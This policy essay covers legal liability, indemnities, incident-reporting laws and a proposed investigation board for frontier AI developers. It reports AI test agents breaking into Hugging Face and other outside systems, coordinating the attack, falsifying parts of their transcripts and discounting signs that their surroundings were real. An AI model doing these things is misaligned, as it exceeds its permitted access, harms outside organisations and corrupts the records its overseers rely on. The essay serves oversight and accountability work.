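A rocket falling on a city could cost more than a company is worth, and insurers may not cover the whole risk. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, therefore lets NASA promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. NASA has given this promise, called an indemnity, to companies working on its Moon rocket and the Orion capsule. The indemnity generally covers ordinary negligence, but not willful misconduct or bad faith by a company's senior officials.

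In 1988, Congress set up a different system for commercial launches. The company buys insurance for the largest loss that the FAA thinks reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The government would cover roughly the next $3 billion if Congress approved the money, and the company would be liable for anything above that. No accident has ever triggered the government's share.

Close supervision can also protect a contractor from liability. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a military helicopter that a manufacturer was not liable for a design defect if the government had approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company had warned of any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. Victims can rarely sue the government over such design choices, so official approval of a design can leave them with nobody to sue.

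A government-sponsored AI developer would have good reason to ask for an indemnity. If CAISI asked a company to test a model's hacking ability without safeguards, and the model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would sue the company, which would reply that the government had ordered the test. The government could fairly cover work that it requested and specified. Covering everything else the company did would be much riskier, because fear of paying for damage is one of the few things that might slow down a rushed experiment.

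An indemnity could therefore list the covered tests, leave the company to pay the first part of any claim, and lapse if the company broke the containment rules or hid an incident. Another model comes from nuclear power. Each US reactor carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors must contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. A similar pool among the few frontier developers would give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but it might also give them all a reason to play down one another's accidents.

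### Models that entered outside companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside companies' computer systems while being tested. The most thorough outside investigation was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. According to Hugging Face, the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

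OpenAI had a warning before the attack began on July 11. On July 4, heavy activity by its agents caused an outage, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, made changes, and approved a restart on July 7. In NASA's terms, OpenAI had a close call and went back to work within three days, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle after it lost foam. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible for the break-in until at least a week after they began misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

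OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. The terms differed greatly from those of the Columbia inquiry:

- The investigators were at OpenAI for six days in total. The company had planned for two but invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence.
- OpenAI chose the dates they could cover. Their remit left out earlier incidents in training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another incident.
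- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. It also allowed the report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning.
- METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing to run its analysis.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It handed over about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. METR said OpenAI's redactions had not hidden anything else important to its conclusions, and thanked the company for bringing outsiders in early.

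The evidence was hard to trust. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators did not have time to read all the material, so they relied on other AI agents, which often made mistakes and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

METR described in detail what the agents did, but it could not establish which parts of their training had caused the behavior. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators were not authorized to follow this up. METR had recently proposed that independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It accepted that a full inquiry might take weeks or months.

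An investigator who needs a company's permission for the next inquiry has a reason to go easy on the company in the current one. METR conceded in a footnote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its choices in editing the report, though it stood by its findings.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering conclusion, but it was investigating its own faulty test.

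In May, before the Hugging Face attack, METR documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

### California's lawsuit

Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to prepare for a Senate inquiry (IAPP, 2026), and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from the company. California went furthest, as its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month, and sued on November 16.

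The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by sending blog posts and redacted messages instead of a full account. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

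OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

California is asking a court to make OpenAI change how it works, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities the state sued, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends largely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each entity, the total would be $400,000, which a company with Anthropic's revenue would take in in about three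 minutes. If each of a million misled users counted instead, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each entity. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties under the same law against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never give to an outsider it had invited in. It also encourages the company to have lawyers review everything its engineers write about an incident. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents is now evidence against it, and other developers will have noticed. Companies will have a reason to disclose more if the state wins mainly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but a reason to record fewer incidents if it wins mainly because OpenAI had them.

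### What AI companies must report

No federal law requires frontier developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. Some must report it under state or European rules.

| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
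| New York, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, with fines possible since August 2026 | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

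The Hugging Face attack fits these rules badly. Nobody died or was injured, so in California it would probably count only as deception. The developer must report deception when a model uses it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, but a company could argue for months over whether the risk was materially greater. A similar question about Starliner delayed NASA for 21 months.

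The European duty applies to powerful models on the EU market. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so the company could argue that the duty did not cover most of them.

These laws would work better if they listed the events companies must report instead of requiring companies to judge the risk. They could require a developer to report any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, disables a monitor or alters its own records, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer could then send its first report without working out how close the incident had come to a catastrophe.

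The public would still know little, because California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public incident monitor, but it draws on news coverage and misses incidents that companies keep secret.

### A standing investigation board

In November 2026 lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). President Biden had created a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order in 2021. In 2024 it published a harsh report on the security failures at Microsoft that let Chinese hackers read officials' e-mail. The board had no power to demand documents, and its members, some from technology companies, served part-time. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed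 them while they were studying Chinese attacks on American telephone networks.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is more durable because Congress established it by law. It has about 400 staff, can issue subpoenas, and chooses many of its own cases. Manufacturers and airlines help its investigators gather facts but do not write the conclusions. The board cannot fine anyone, and people suing for damages cannot use its final reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.

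An AI board with similar powers could have set its own dates for the Hugging Face inquiry and pursued the question about training. It could also have compared the incident with the others at OpenAI and with Anthropic's, which no invited investigator had enough access to do. It would need full-time staff already cleared to see confidential material, and computers for rerunning the models. Because agents may tamper with their own logs, developers would have to keep a copy of the logs that their models could not reach.

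The board would investigate, and other agencies would handle the penalties. Those agencies should punish concealment much more heavily than the incident. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lost fees and delays, and outsiders would discover only one in five hidden incidents. The company would save money on average by staying silent unless the penalty for concealment was more than $50 million.

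Until Congress creates such a board, the government could write some of these duties into its contracts. A developer that sells to the government would have to report listed events for all its models, preserve the logs, and admit investigators the government chooses.
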